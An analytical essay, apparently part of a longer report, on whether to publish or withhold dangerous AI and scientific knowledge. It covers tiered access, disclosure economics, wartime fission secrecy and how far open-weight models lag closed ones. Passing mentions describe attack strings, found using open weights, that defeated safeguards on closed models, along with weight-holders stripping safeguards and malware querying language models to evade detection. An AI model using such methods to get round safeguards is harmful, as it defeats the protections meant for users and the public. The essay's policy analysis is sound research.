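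In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) propose a tiered scheme for open-weight models, which anyone can normally download and modify. Most models would remain open to download. If a model exceeded a defined danger threshold but offered clear scientific benefits, only researchers with checked credentials could download it. Other people could experiment in a "sandbox", a controlled environment that doesn't give them the model's weights. For comparison, they cite UK Biobank and dbGaP, which give approved researchers access to sensitive biomedical data.

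Özcan and colleagues don't set the danger thresholds, which are the hardest part of their proposal. They ask government AI safety institutes and experts in fields such as biology to help develop them. The proposal also needs developers to agree. Özcan and colleagues point out that in 2025 Anthropic considered its closed model Opus 4 a potentially high risk for chemical, biological and nuclear misuse, while the Chinese company DeepSeek offered a model for download that scored higher on general tests. Those tests did not measure the dangers Anthropic was worried about, so the two models may not have been equally risky. Still, vetting users of one model achieves little if they can download an equally dangerous one elsewhere. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier.

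### Problems with choosing who gets access

Vetting favours people at established institutions over independent researchers with the same skills, because an employer or a university address is easy to check. Zellers told Shevlane that an educational address might help people who asked him for Grover.

Suppose 1,000 people apply for access and 10 of them intend harm. A hypothetical check that admits 80 percent of the honest applicants and 20 percent of the dangerous ones would let in 792 honest people and two dangerous ones, and turn away 198 honest people. A stricter check might stop the last two dangerous applicants, but it would probably also exclude more people with unusual backgrounds, who sometimes solve problems that specialists can't.

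Advocates of selective access can reply that the strictness of the check should depend on what people ask for. Almost anyone could use a sandbox, while only a few could receive a copy of a dangerous model. This would help many outsiders, but not those who need to take a model apart or change it, as Zellers did.

A leak becomes more likely as more people hold copies. If 100 approved recipients each have an independent 1 percent chance of leaking their copy, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, and somebody posted the files publicly within about a week. Structured access reduces this risk because the developer does not hand out copies, though thieves may still try to steal the developer's own. A leak also does less harm if defenders have already finished their repairs.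 Keeping the files secure does not stop other people from building their own versions, as they did with GPT-2.

Anyone who grants access can refuse it to critics or take it away from them. Because OpenAI had the power to approve projects on GPT-2, it could have turned down research that might embarrass it, whether or not it ever did. Companies have similar power over their own researchers. In 2020 Google's internal reviewers asked Timnit Gebru to hold off publishing a paper on the risks of large language models, and she left the company after the dispute that followed. Google said the paper did not yet meet its standards, but many outsiders suspected that it wanted to suppress criticism.

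An independent custodian would reduce this problem. So would a contract that lets researchers publish their conclusions and requires the developer to give reasons for ending access. Consulting an outside body is not enough if the developer controls what the public learns. Salesforce consulted the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit with many member organisations, before releasing its model in 2019. The nonprofit's staff gave Salesforce a list of questions and signed confidentiality agreements, but its member organisations took no part. Salesforce answered the questions privately and declined to show Shevlane the answers.

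Finally, a delay helps only if defenders use it. In April 2019, two months after the GPT-2 announcement, a member of OpenAI's policy team warned a colleague that they had nowhere near enough research to make good decisions about the larger versions. Zellers's detectors were a possible defence, but he acknowledged that they would work only if websites used them and readers cared whether an article was real.

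Early access may also fail to reveal a defence against some dangers. One researcher told Shevlane that giving everyone early nuclear technology would not have produced great defences against nuclear weapons. In such cases, selective access can slow the spread of a capability, but defenders may gain little from the extra time.

A delay is easier to justify when a few identifiable people can fix the problem. Horvitz's team could alert the companies that screen DNA orders, which had a patch to install. With GPT-2, the people who would have had to prepare included everyone who published or read text online.

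## Does publication help attackers or defenders more?

Whether a defence exists is one of several factors that decide who gains from a publication. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) list such factors in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*. The offence-defence balance of a piece of knowledge is whether sharing it helps attackers or defenders more. They borrowed the idea from scholars of war, who ask whether a weapon such as the machine gun makes it easier to attack or to defend.

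Shevlane and Dafoe considered only deliberate misuse and protection against it. They left out the other benefits of publishing, such as economic growth, further discoveries and public oversight of laboratories. A finding could therefore help attackers more than defenders and still be worth publishing.

### What attackers gain

Publication makes no difference to attackers who would have had the knowledge anyway, whether by discovering it themselves or by getting it from other attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe call this "counterfactual possession". If only a few laboratories could make the discovery, and nobody in them wants to misuse it, publication gives attackers something they would have lacked. But it may give nothing new to attackers who are government specialists.

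Researchers often also justify publishing a result by saying that another group will soon publish it. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should disregard this and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. Otherwise, ten laboratories could each publish because they expected the other nine to. Shevlane and Dafoe's rule makes sense only where researchers can influence one another.

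Publication helps attackers only if they can understand and apply what is published. A paper may contain everything needed for an attack, or only one of many steps, the rest of which require money, equipment and skill. Knowledge meant for defence can also help attackers, since someone who knows how a detection system works has a better chance of evading it.

The people who gain most from publication are capable enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone". Suppose that 1,000 people would misuse a finding if they could. If 900 could not apply it even after reading the paper, and 10 would discover it themselves, publication would enable only the other 90 to misuse it.

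The number of people who could use a discovery but not make it themselves varies from one discovery to another. If only a handful of the world's best scientists could make it, this group includes nearly everyone able to use it. Ready-made attack code extends the group to people with very little skill.

Different parts of an AI publication matter to different people. The scientific insight matters most to skilled groups that were close to finding it themselves. The code matters most to less skilled people, because experts could rewrite it from the paper. The trained weights matter most to people who cannot afford to train a model. Withholding the code therefore does little to stop a well-funded expert. It may not stop beginners for long either, since a published idea often prompts other people to build tools that are easier to use.

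### What defenders gain

Defenders may also have had the knowledge without publication. A warning is valuable when a system has many hidden weaknesses and nobody knows which one attackers will use, but redundant when a technology has a single, obvious misuse. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that the defenders against AI misuse are sometimes technology companies such as Facebook, which employ many AI researchers. These companies are among the most likely to make the relevant discovery themselves, so publication may add little to their defences while helping less capable attackers. Smaller companies without research staff would depend more on what others publish.

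If the knowledge is new to defenders, the benefit of publishing it also depends on how many more people will look for a solution once they hear of the problem, and whether they have the skill and money to find one. The strongest argument for sharing is that the solution may come from an outsider nobody thought to ask.

Publishing a weakness lets more people look for a solution, but this doesn't help if no solution exists. Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether a small change would remove the weakness or whether it is part of how the system works. They also ask whether defenders can detect an attack, whether detecting it would stop or deter the attacker, and whether the attack is too powerful for any defence.

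A solution also has to reach the people at risk. The owner of a website can repair it once for all its users, but people have to replace their own locks or change their own social habits, and some will decide that the cost or inconvenience is too high.

### A simple calculation

Shevlane and Dafoe did not turn these factors into a formula. The one below is a separate illustration with invented numbers. Let N be the number of capable attackers and v the rate at which they succeed, with 0 for the situation without publication and 1 for the situation after it. If every successful attack does the same harm, publication lowers harm only if

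N₁ × v₁ < N₀ × v₀

How far N rises depends on whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge without publication and how well they can apply it. How far v falls depends on whether a defence exists, how much effort goes into finding it and how hard it is to spread.

Suppose that 10 attackers already know of a weakness and that each would succeed, causing one unit of harm.

| What the discoverer does | Attackers | Success rate | Harm | What the case assumes |
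|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says nothing | 10 | 100% | 10 | No more attackers learn of the weakness, and defenders never do |
| Publishes, and a patch follows | 40 | 10% | 4 | Publication brings in 30 more attackers, and a patch stops 90% of attacks before they can act |
| Publishes, with no defence | 40 | 100% | 40 | The same 30 attackers arrive, and defenders can do nothing with the warning |
| Warns defenders privately | 10 | 10% | 1 | The people warned can make the same patch without outside help, and no attacker learns from it |

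Publication raises the number of attackers from 10 to 40 in both cases, but it is much better than silence in one and much worse in the other. With four times as many attackers, a defence has to stop more than 75 percent of attacks for publication to reduce harm. If only 60 percent of users install a perfect patch, 40 × 0.4 = 16 units of harm remain, compared with 10 without publication.

Timing matters as well. If the patch arrives m months after publication and the 40 attackers are active throughout, the average harm over the first year is

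(40 × m + 4 × (12 − m)) / 12

This equals 10 when m is 2, so publication does better than silence over the year only if the patch is in place within two months.

The private warning does best, but it relies on demanding assumptions. If the company ignores the warning, harm stays at 10, whereas publication might have forced the company to act and reduced harm to 4. With these numbers, a private warning is better than publication only if it leads to a defence that stops more than 60 percent of attacks.

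### How the debate went in computer security

Computer security researchers argued for years over whether software companies would act on private warnings. Some posted details of flaws on public mailing lists such as Bugtraq before a patch existed, sometimes with working attack code. They argued that companies would fix flaws sooner if the public knew about them. Their opponents replied that publishing before a patch left users defenceless. A coordination centre called CERT/CC collected reports of flaws and published advisories with enough technical detail for users to protect themselves.

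A 2004 theoretical analysis by Ashish Arora, Rahul Telang and Hao Xu concluded that giving vendors a limited period to repair a flaw before the public hears of it is better than either secrecy or instant disclosure. The deadline gives vendors a reason to hurry. Many security researchers now follow a similar practice, called coordinated disclosure, in which they tell those who can fix a weakness first and the public later. The private period is often only about a month, and one of the students who copied GPT-2 cited this when criticising OpenAI's much longer delay.

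The evidence that publicity speeds up repairs is fairly good. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) used records from CERT/CC and the security website SecurityFocus. They estimated that disclosure made a patch nearly two and a half times as likely to appear at any given moment. For example, a vendor with a 1 percent chance of releasing a patch each day would take 100 days on average, while one with a 2.5 percent chance would take 40. Vendors also responded faster to severe flaws, and more slowly to flaws that CERT/CC had not disclosed. The data are observational, so flaws that became public early may have differed in other ways, but a second dataset gave consistent results.

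Publicity also seems to attract attackers, though the size of the effect is much less certain. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, used data from 14 honeypots, computers with no legitimate users, connected to the internet to record attacks. They chose 328 flaws at random from a public database and counted attacks on each during nine periods of about a week between November 2002 and December 2003. Some of the flaws were still secret when the recording began, so the researchers could compare attacks before and after publication.

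By one method, publishing a secret flaw added an estimated 0.74 attacks per computer per day, and patching a published flaw removed 0.48. These figures appear to contain an arithmetic error. In the study's table, attacks on published flaws fall from 2.24 a day to 0.28 between the third and fourth periods, but the change is entered as a rise of 1.96. With the sign corrected, the effect of publishing falls to about 0.25 and the effect of patching almost disappears. By another method, which gave each flaw its own baseline, publishing added an estimated 0.11 attacks a day and patching a published flaw added 0.17.

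Only 44 of the 328 flaws attracted any attacks, so a few weeks with many attacks could change the averages greatly. In all the estimates, publication increases attacks, but the estimates differ on how much and on whether a patch then reduces them.

In the honeypot data, the first attack came an average of 40 days after a flaw became public without a patch, but only 16 days after if a patch came out with it. Attackers were probably faster with a patch because they could compare the old and new versions of the program and see what the vendor had changed. This makes the private warning in the table above less effective, because the patch starts to reveal the flaw as soon as users receive it. Users who install the patch late then face more attackers than before.

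Later reports also suggest that the outcome depends on how fast users install patches. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* describes research covering 15 months. For about nine of those months, attackers exploited flaws faster than defenders patched them, and defenders were ahead for the other six. In eWeek, Robert Lemos cited a 2012 academic paper that found attacks increased by a factor of up to 100,000 after the disclosure of flaws for which no patch had existed. The increase can be that large partly because there are so few attacks before disclosure. An attacker who has a secret flaw may use it against a few chosen targets, while criminals who learn of it later may attack every computer they can reach.

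### Whether AI has sped up attacks

Attackers have since become faster. In *M-Trends 2026*, a report on its 2025 cases, Mandiant, the part of Google that investigates computer break-ins, estimated the mean time to exploit a flaw at minus seven days (Kutscher, 2026). On average, attackers began using a flaw a week before its vendor released a patch. Rapid7 (2026), a security company, reported that confirmed exploitation of newly disclosed serious flaws rose from 71 cases to 146 in a year, and that it often began within days of disclosure.

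A negative average does not mean that publication has become more dangerous. Attackers who use a flaw before anyone has announced it did not need publication to learn about it. Defenders still lack that knowledge, which is a reason to tell them sooner. A few flaws that spies used secretly for months could also pull the average below zero, even if attackers took weeks to exploit most others.

The Rapid7 figures are more relevant to publication because they concern attacks after disclosure. Some of the increase could come from better detection or from more flaws to attack. But if attackers now need days instead of weeks, users have much less time to install a patch, and the private period before publication becomes more valuable.

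It is harder to say how much of this is due to AI. Kutscher describes malicious programs that query language models during an attack to avoid detection, and one that looks for AI tools on the victim's computer and uses them to search for configuration files. Still, Mandiant attributed the vast majority of successful intrusions to human mistakes and failures in organisations' systems, and did not regard 2025 as the year when breaches were the direct result of AI.

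Criminals have also become better organised. Some groups break into a network and hand their access to others, who steal data or demand a ransom. The median time for this handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group now often installs the second group's software during the break-in. Changes like this could speed up attacks without AI. However, none of these figures goes beyond 2025, so they don't measure the effects of the more capable models released since then.

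### Fields where defence is harder

Software is an unusually favourable case for publication. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch usually removes the flaw completely, and computers can install it automatically over the internet. Attackers also have a constant supply of flaws to find for themselves, so secrecy offers less protection than it would for a rare scientific discovery. Shevlane and Dafoe compare software with fields that lack some or all of these conditions.

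In 2003 the computer security researcher Matt Blaze published a weakness in the master-key systems used in many offices, hotels and apartment buildings. He showed that someone with an ordinary key to one door could work out the key that opens all of them. Blaze wrote that the only simple and completely effective countermeasure was to give up master keys. Building owners find master keys useful, and replacing a master-key system means changing the locks by hand. Locksmiths called Blaze irresponsible.

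Blaze was following the custom in computer security, where publishing a flaw usually leads to a repair. People in the field often say that disclosure lets users decide for themselves how to respond, which is a good argument if users have a good option. Owners who learned of the weakness could either pay for an expensive replacement or live with a flaw that more people now knew how to exploit, so disclosure did not necessarily make them safer.

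Defences against disease take even longer to develop. Research on how a virus becomes more dangerous can help people make a vaccine or drug, but for some viruses they may never succeed. There is still no HIV vaccine after decades of work. The case for publication is stronger if researchers could develop an effective treatment within a reasonable time.

Nuclear weapons are the extreme case, because the knowledge needed for attack is of almost no use for defence. A blueprint for a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone design better bunkers. Shevlane and Dafoe acknowledge that a country with nuclear weapons may deter an attack by threatening to retaliate. But deterrence makes war less likely only by giving more countries the means to destroy cities, and it fails against anyone who isn't afraid of retaliation.

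Shevlane and Dafoe think AI research is often closer to these fields than to software, because many misuses of AI exploit ordinary social habits. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive over the telephone, exploiting people's habit of recognising each other by voice. A software update can't remove that habit, and few people would want to lose it.

Automatic detection could help, but a system that checked every telephone call for artificial speech might require surveillance of private conversations and would sometimes flag real people. Attackers can also use a detector to improve their attacks. When the team behind Grover, the model for writing fake news, discarded every article that its detector caught, the remaining articles were harder to detect. Training the detector on many of these articles restored its accuracy, but a defender would first have to obtain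 them.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. They reasoned from general properties of the field and did not measure how often this happens. Their conclusion also applies less well to weaknesses in a model that a company runs on its own computers. If someone finds a prompt that defeats the model's safeguards, the company can try to fix the problem for all its users at once, as the owner of a website can. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can no longer do this.

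### The argument over open-weight models

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, applied this reasoning to open-weight models. ("Foundation models" are general-purpose AI models that people adapt to many tasks.) Seger and colleagues accepted that openness had done more good than harm for most software and AI up to that time. They expected the balance to shift towards attackers as models became more capable, for four reasons:

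- Attackers who have the weights can disable a model's safeguards and train it further to add dangerous abilities.
- Openness shows attackers many more ways to exploit a model than they could easily have discovered.
- Research on a model's weaknesses takes a lot of time and money, and the fixes are often difficult.
- Developers can't ensure that people who have already downloaded a model will adopt an improved version.

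Researchers used the weights of two open models to find strings of characters that made the models obey harmful requests, and the same strings worked on closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. This is some evidence that one developer's openness can affect other developers. Advocates of sharing could argue that openness helped defenders here, because the researchers found a weakness in closed models that the companies then had a chance to fix. Seger and colleagues concluded that developers should not release some highly capable models openly, "at least not initially", though release might become safe as defences improved.

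Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argued that most warnings about open models left out a necessary comparison. Showing that a criminal could use an open model is not enough, because the criminal might do just as well with a search engine, older software or a closed model. What matters is the marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds to what people could already do without it. To estimate it, they proposed six steps:

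1. Describe the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
2. Establish how much of this harm already happens without open models.
3. Establish how well existing defences work.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete. One of the six was by Seger and colleagues, and Kapoor's team rated its discussion of cyberattacks as giving no evidence of marginal risk. They added that an incomplete analysis could still be right.

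Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for automated searches for software flaws but considerable for fake sexual images of real people. Attackers had long had tools for finding software flaws, defenders could use the same models to find and repair flaws first, and Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that attackers had succeeded with open models. People had made fake sexual images with Photoshop for years, but open models made it much easier for non-experts to produce them and had already caused clear harm. Because the models ran on ordinary phones and laptops, nobody could realistically withdraw them.

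These results are a good argument against treating all misuse of open models as one problem. But they don't refute Seger and colleagues, who were mainly worried about models that did not exist yet. Nobody can measure the harm from such a model until after its release, when it is too late to recall it. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that their method does not cover unknown dangers or weigh the risks of a release against its benefits.

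Marginal risk also depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose each of ten successive models increases the number of capable attackers by 10 percent. Each developer can truthfully say that its release added little, yet after all ten there are about 2.6 times as many attackers as at the start (1.1¹⁰). This is why Shevlane and Dafoe wanted researchers to consider what the whole field should do. But a developer that withholds its model while nine others publish prevents only a small part of the harm and gives up all the benefits of that model. Although marginal risk is a fair measure of what one release does, it is a poor way to judge whether a field's publication norm is safe.

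Both papers' descriptions of what models can do are now mostly out of date, and some of their premises no longer hold. Seger and colleagues thought the models of 2023 had arguably not crossed the threshold for the most extreme risks. Anthropic's concern about misuse of Opus 4 in 2025 was one company's precaution and does not prove that the model could cause a catastrophe, but developers can no longer assume the danger is still in the future.

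Kapoor and colleagues relied partly on two studies from early 2024, which found that language models did not significantly improve people's access to the information needed for a biological attack, compared with the internet alone. Those studies could only test the models of the time, so they are weak evidence about much more capable later models. Kapoor and colleagues also argued that information may not be the main obstacle to such an attack. That argument does not depend on a particular model and could still be correct.

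Their low estimate for searches for software flaws depended on the assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that the balance would not change dramatically as models improved. Mandiant's cases show that criminals had begun to use AI during attacks by 2025, though Kutscher's examples involve hiding from detection and searching a victim's computer, not finding new flaws. The estimate that attacks begin a week before the patch more directly challenges the assumption about access, because it means that in many cases attackers found the flaw first, whatever tools the defenders had.

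## How long can technical knowledge be kept back?

Withholding a technical finding usually delays its spread rather than preventing it, so the value of withholding depends on how long the delay lasts and what people do with the time. Advocates of withholding tend to expect delays long enough to matter, while advocates of sharing tend to expect short ones. Evidence can settle part of this disagreement, because historians have studied how some secrets got out and researchers now measure how quickly AI capabilities spread.

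### How secrets get out

Knowledge can escape in several ways even if the people who hold it never publish it:

- Other researchers discover it independently.
- Someone trusted with it leaks it, which is how the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model became public.
- Spies or hackers steal it. In 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union a description of the plutonium bomb.
- Employees change jobs and take what they know with them, including things they never wrote down.
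- Outsiders work it out from a product, or from a sudden silence in the journals.

Reverse-engineering a product has become cheaper. The developers of the Firefox browser publish the code for a fix before the updated browser reaches users. *Open-weight models*, a page by the research institute Epoch AI, lists an October 2026 report in which an AI model turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

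A company can also train its own model on the answers of a competitor's model, a practice called distillation. This may let it reproduce some of the competitor's abilities without learning how the competitor created them. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of distilling from Anthropic. Several leading Chinese laboratories dispute that their progress comes from distillation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*.

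A secret lasts only until one of these routes succeeds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a finding gets out at an average rate of 0.5 times a year through independent discovery, 0.3 through departing staff, 0.1 through theft and 0.1 through leaks. If the rates are constant and independent, its expected lifetime is

1 / (0.5 + 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 1 year

Stopping all theft would extend this to 1 / 0.9 years, or about 13 months. Better security therefore adds little time when rivals are close to making the discovery themselves. It adds much more for something they would struggle to recreate, such as the weights of a very expensive model.

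### The attempt to keep nuclear fission secret

In December 1938, scientists in Germany found that a uranium nucleus can split when a neutron, one of the particles in an atom's core, hits it. If each split released more than one new neutron, those neutrons could split further nuclei and start a chain reaction, which might power a reactor or a bomb.

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had escaped Nazi persecution, began worrying about chain reactions in 1933. In 1935 he suggested that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in a few countries. The leading British physicists thought his chain reaction was unworkable and that secrecy had no place in science. In *Scientists with a secret* (1976), the historian Spencer Weart used letters and interviews to reconstruct what happened when Szilard tried again.

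In January 1939 Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep fission research secret. Fermi answered, "Nuts!" He thought a chain reaction unlikely and considered it prudent to play down the possibility, while Szilard thought it prudent to assume the worst. On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose team in Paris was working on the same problem. In *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalled proposing that physicists in England, France and America discuss the matter privately and publish nothing if fission released neutrons.

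In his letter, Szilard promised to cable Joliot if the Americans agreed on anything. Fermi wrote to Joliot two days later without mentioning secrecy. No cable came for weeks, and in March Joliot's team published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

The Columbia physicists had found the same thing, but Fermi reluctantly agreed to delay their papers. Szilard's friends then cabled Paris with a fuller plan. Physicists would still send papers to journals to prove who had made each discovery first, but the journals would not print them until it was safe. Cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts in the meantime. Two prominent British physicists promised support, a laboratory in Washington agreed to hold back its papers, and Niels Bohr went along despite his doubts.

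Joliot refused. He believed in the international fellowship of scientists, and he doubted that everyone would keep to an agreement proposed, as far as he knew, by two refugees with little standing at Columbia. If others published first, his team might lose the money it needed to develop nuclear power. He expected copies of the papers to reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway. An American news service had also wrongly reported that the Washington laboratory had already announced his team's result.

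On 22 April 1939 *Nature* published the French team's estimate that each fission released between three and four neutrons, though the true figure is about 2.5. The paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. One of them warned the British government, and three German scientists alerted their own authorities in two letters. Weart concludes that the paper set off official research programmes in both countries, and perhaps in the Soviet Union.

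After war broke out in September, scientists in France, Germany and Britain stopped publishing on fission, but those in the United States mostly continued. Szilard withheld a paper on how a reactor could work. In the spring of 1940, Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so graphite, a form of carbon, could be used to slow neutrons in a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep the measurement secret, but he complied after a senior colleague asked too. Louis Turner, at Princeton, withheld a paper predicting that a reactor would produce a new element, later called plutonium, that could also undergo fission.

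In June two physicists at Berkeley published the first step of the process Turner had described, because they had not seen its connection to fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had just persuaded journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee before printing them. Within weeks the committee controlled what American scientists published on fission, without government involvement.

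### What the secrecy achieved

Weart thinks publishing the graphite measurement might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Later in 1940, German scientists wrongly concluded from their own experiments that carbon absorbed too many neutrons. They turned to heavy water, which contains a rare form of hydrogen, and never obtained enough of it.

Not all historians give the mistake this much weight. In Mark Walker's account of the German programme, another German physicist recognised that impurities in the graphite could explain the result, and army officials preferred heavy water because they expected sufficiently pure graphite to cost too much. If Walker is right, Fermi's figure might have changed their estimate of the cost without changing their decision. Germany also never made the industrial effort needed to build a bomb.

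The secrecy also harmed the Allies. The French scientists who escaped to Britain in 1940 were committed to heavy water, and the British followed them in considering carbon an unlikely choice. Fermi's result could have corrected them too. Szilard's 1939 plan would have avoided this by sharing the manuscripts with friendly laboratories.

Stopping publication can itself reveal that research has become secret. In 1940 the Soviet physicists Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak reported in the American journal *Physical Review* that uranium nuclei sometimes split without being struck. According to the bookseller JF Ptak Science Books, the paper was of direct interest to hundreds of nuclear physicists but then became "publicly invisible". When Flerov looked for responses in 1942, he found none, and he noticed that leading American physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He correctly concluded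 that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin. His letter was not the government's only warning, because Soviet spies had already reported on British research.

Advocates of withholding can point out that scientists voluntarily withheld Turner's paper and the graphite measurement, both important details, even after the basic idea was public. They can add that Joliot's decision to publish alerted Germany. Advocates of sharing can answer that it also alerted Britain, where Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls worked out in 1940 that a bomb was feasible. They can also point out that the 1939 plan collapsed when one laboratory refused.

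History suggests that a difficult measurement is easier to keep back than a general idea that many people are pursuing. Between June 1939 and February 1940, groups in the United States, France, Germany and the Soviet Union all worked out that a reactor was possible if they could find a suitable material to slow the neutrons, and none of them published it. Finding out that graphite was suitable took a precise experiment, which the Germans got wrong. Even that secrecy took a world war to establish, and companies competing to sell AI models have no comparable reason to cooperate.

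### Skills that papers do not convey

Tacit knowledge is practical skill that people learn by doing and cannot fully put into words. It is difficult to pass on even when its owners want to. A written method may not mention how to tell that a material is slightly wrong, because an experienced worker no longer thinks about it. Someone who follows the published steps exactly can fail without knowing why.

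In a 1995 study, the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi examined the role of this skill in building nuclear weapons, using the histories of several countries' programmes and interviews with weapons designers. Later programmes generally took longer than the first, though they should have been quicker if building a bomb were mostly a matter of following instructions. The Soviet Union needed four years after the war despite the information from Fuchs, and Britain needed more than five years after deciding in 1947 to build a bomb, although British scientists had worked at Los Alamos.

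MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that nuclear weapons designers relied on judgement gained from working with experienced colleagues and from tests. They suggested that if countries stopped designing these weapons and no new designers learned the skill, the world could in a sense "uninvent" them. A later government would still have the documents, but it would have to rediscover much of how to use them.

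The slower programmes also had less money and industrial support than the wartime American project, and obtaining the nuclear material took years. So the dates alone can't show how much of the delay came from missing skills. The designers' own accounts are better evidence that these skills mattered, though people may overrate how hard their own expertise is to replace.

Tacit knowledge makes it safer to publish a method that takes practice, but not much safer to release a finished product. People who download a trained AI model's weights can use the results of its developers' skill without acquiring that skill. Copying the training process from a paper is harder. A student who tried to reproduce GPT-2 ended up with a much weaker model.

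AI may also make some tacit knowledge easier to replace. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that models outperformed experts with doctorates on questions about solving problems in the laboratory. Good written advice could help a beginner work out why an experiment failed, but the beginner would still need to be able to carry out the experiment, so these tests don't show that tacit knowledge is no longer a barrier.

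### How fast AI capabilities spread

The best available measurements compare open-weight models with the leading companies' closed models. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January. It scored models on an index that combines many standard tests. For each day, it found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open model, and counted the days since then as the lag.

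To allow for uncertainty in the scores, the researchers recalculated the index many times from random samples of the test results. They counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5 percent of these recalculations. This standard is generous, and when they instead required the open model's main score to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag grew to six months.

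For example, the open model Kimi K2.6 came out on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.6. That was higher than GPT-5, which came out in August 2025 and scored 150.0, but lower than Gemini 3 Pro, which came out on 18 November 2025 and scored 153.5. By the stricter standard, Kimi K2.6 was therefore about five months behind on the day of its release, and the lag grew daily until someone released a better open model.

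Both figures may be too low. Companies sometimes keep their most capable models to themselves, and open models tend to do worse on private tests, whose questions their developers haven't seen. The analysis *How far behind are open models* found that public tests understated the gap by almost a factor of two.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, measured a more dangerous ability. AISI tested models on 70 short computer security tasks, with five attempts at each, and on simulated attacks against whole networks. One simulation had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open model released in June, matched closed models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind. On the 32-step simulation, GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released nearly seven months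 before it.

AISI put the two models' lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. However, DeepSeek V4-Pro was more than seven months behind on the long simulation, where it did worse than a model released seven months earlier that had not been among the best at the time. The networks also had no defenders trying to stop the attack. AISI considered the simulations weaker evidence than the short tasks because it had fewer of them.

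Newer estimates mostly fall within the same range. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported in October on the successor to GLM-5.2. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) counted the days open models took to reach earlier leading scores.

| Date | Source | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General ability, average since January 2023 | About 3 months |
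| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter standard |
| July 2026 | AISI | Computer security, two models | 4 to 7 months |
| October 2026 | Barry | Computer security, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | General scores, Kimi K3.1 Pro and Amazon Ergo | 93 and 177 days |

These figures don't establish whether the gap is growing or shrinking, because the tests and methods differ. In November 2026 Tom's Hardware reported that the gap could reach nine months if restrictions on chips and better defences against distillation slowed Chinese developers, who make many of the open models. AISI also warned that its results could not be used to predict how soon open models would match the large jumps in cyber ability that two closed models made in April. In July, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested a newer open model,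 Kimi K3, and found that it was still significantly below the latest closed models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

### A lag in performance is not the life of a secret

An AI company may be able to keep a training method secret for longer than the four to seven months it takes another model to reach the same scores, because that model's developers may have used a different method. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* argues that the simplest explanation for that model's success is that its maker, Z.ai, which grew out of a university project that released its first model in 2021, is very good at its work. If that is right, the leading companies' methods could still be secret even though their advantage has shrunk. Distillation could also reduce their advantage without revealing their methods.

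Rivals may understand a method but lack the chips to use it at the same scale, so the lag before they catch up can overstate how long the method stayed secret. The lag is also counted from a model's release, by which time its developers may have been using the method for months, as when Anthropic held back the first version of Claude.

The speed of catching up also varies widely. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, open developers needed more than a year to match GPT-4. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering. The first highly capable open model of this kind followed only four months later, though it did not fully catch up. Seeing that the approach worked may have helped others decide to pursue it, as news of a successful bomb would.

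The performance lag is the more useful number for defenders worried about what criminals can do, because an attack does the same damage however the attacker's model was trained. AISI describes this lag as time to prepare. A company deciding whether to publish a method needs to know how long others would take to find or obtain it, and nobody has measured that well.

### "Someone else will publish it anyway"

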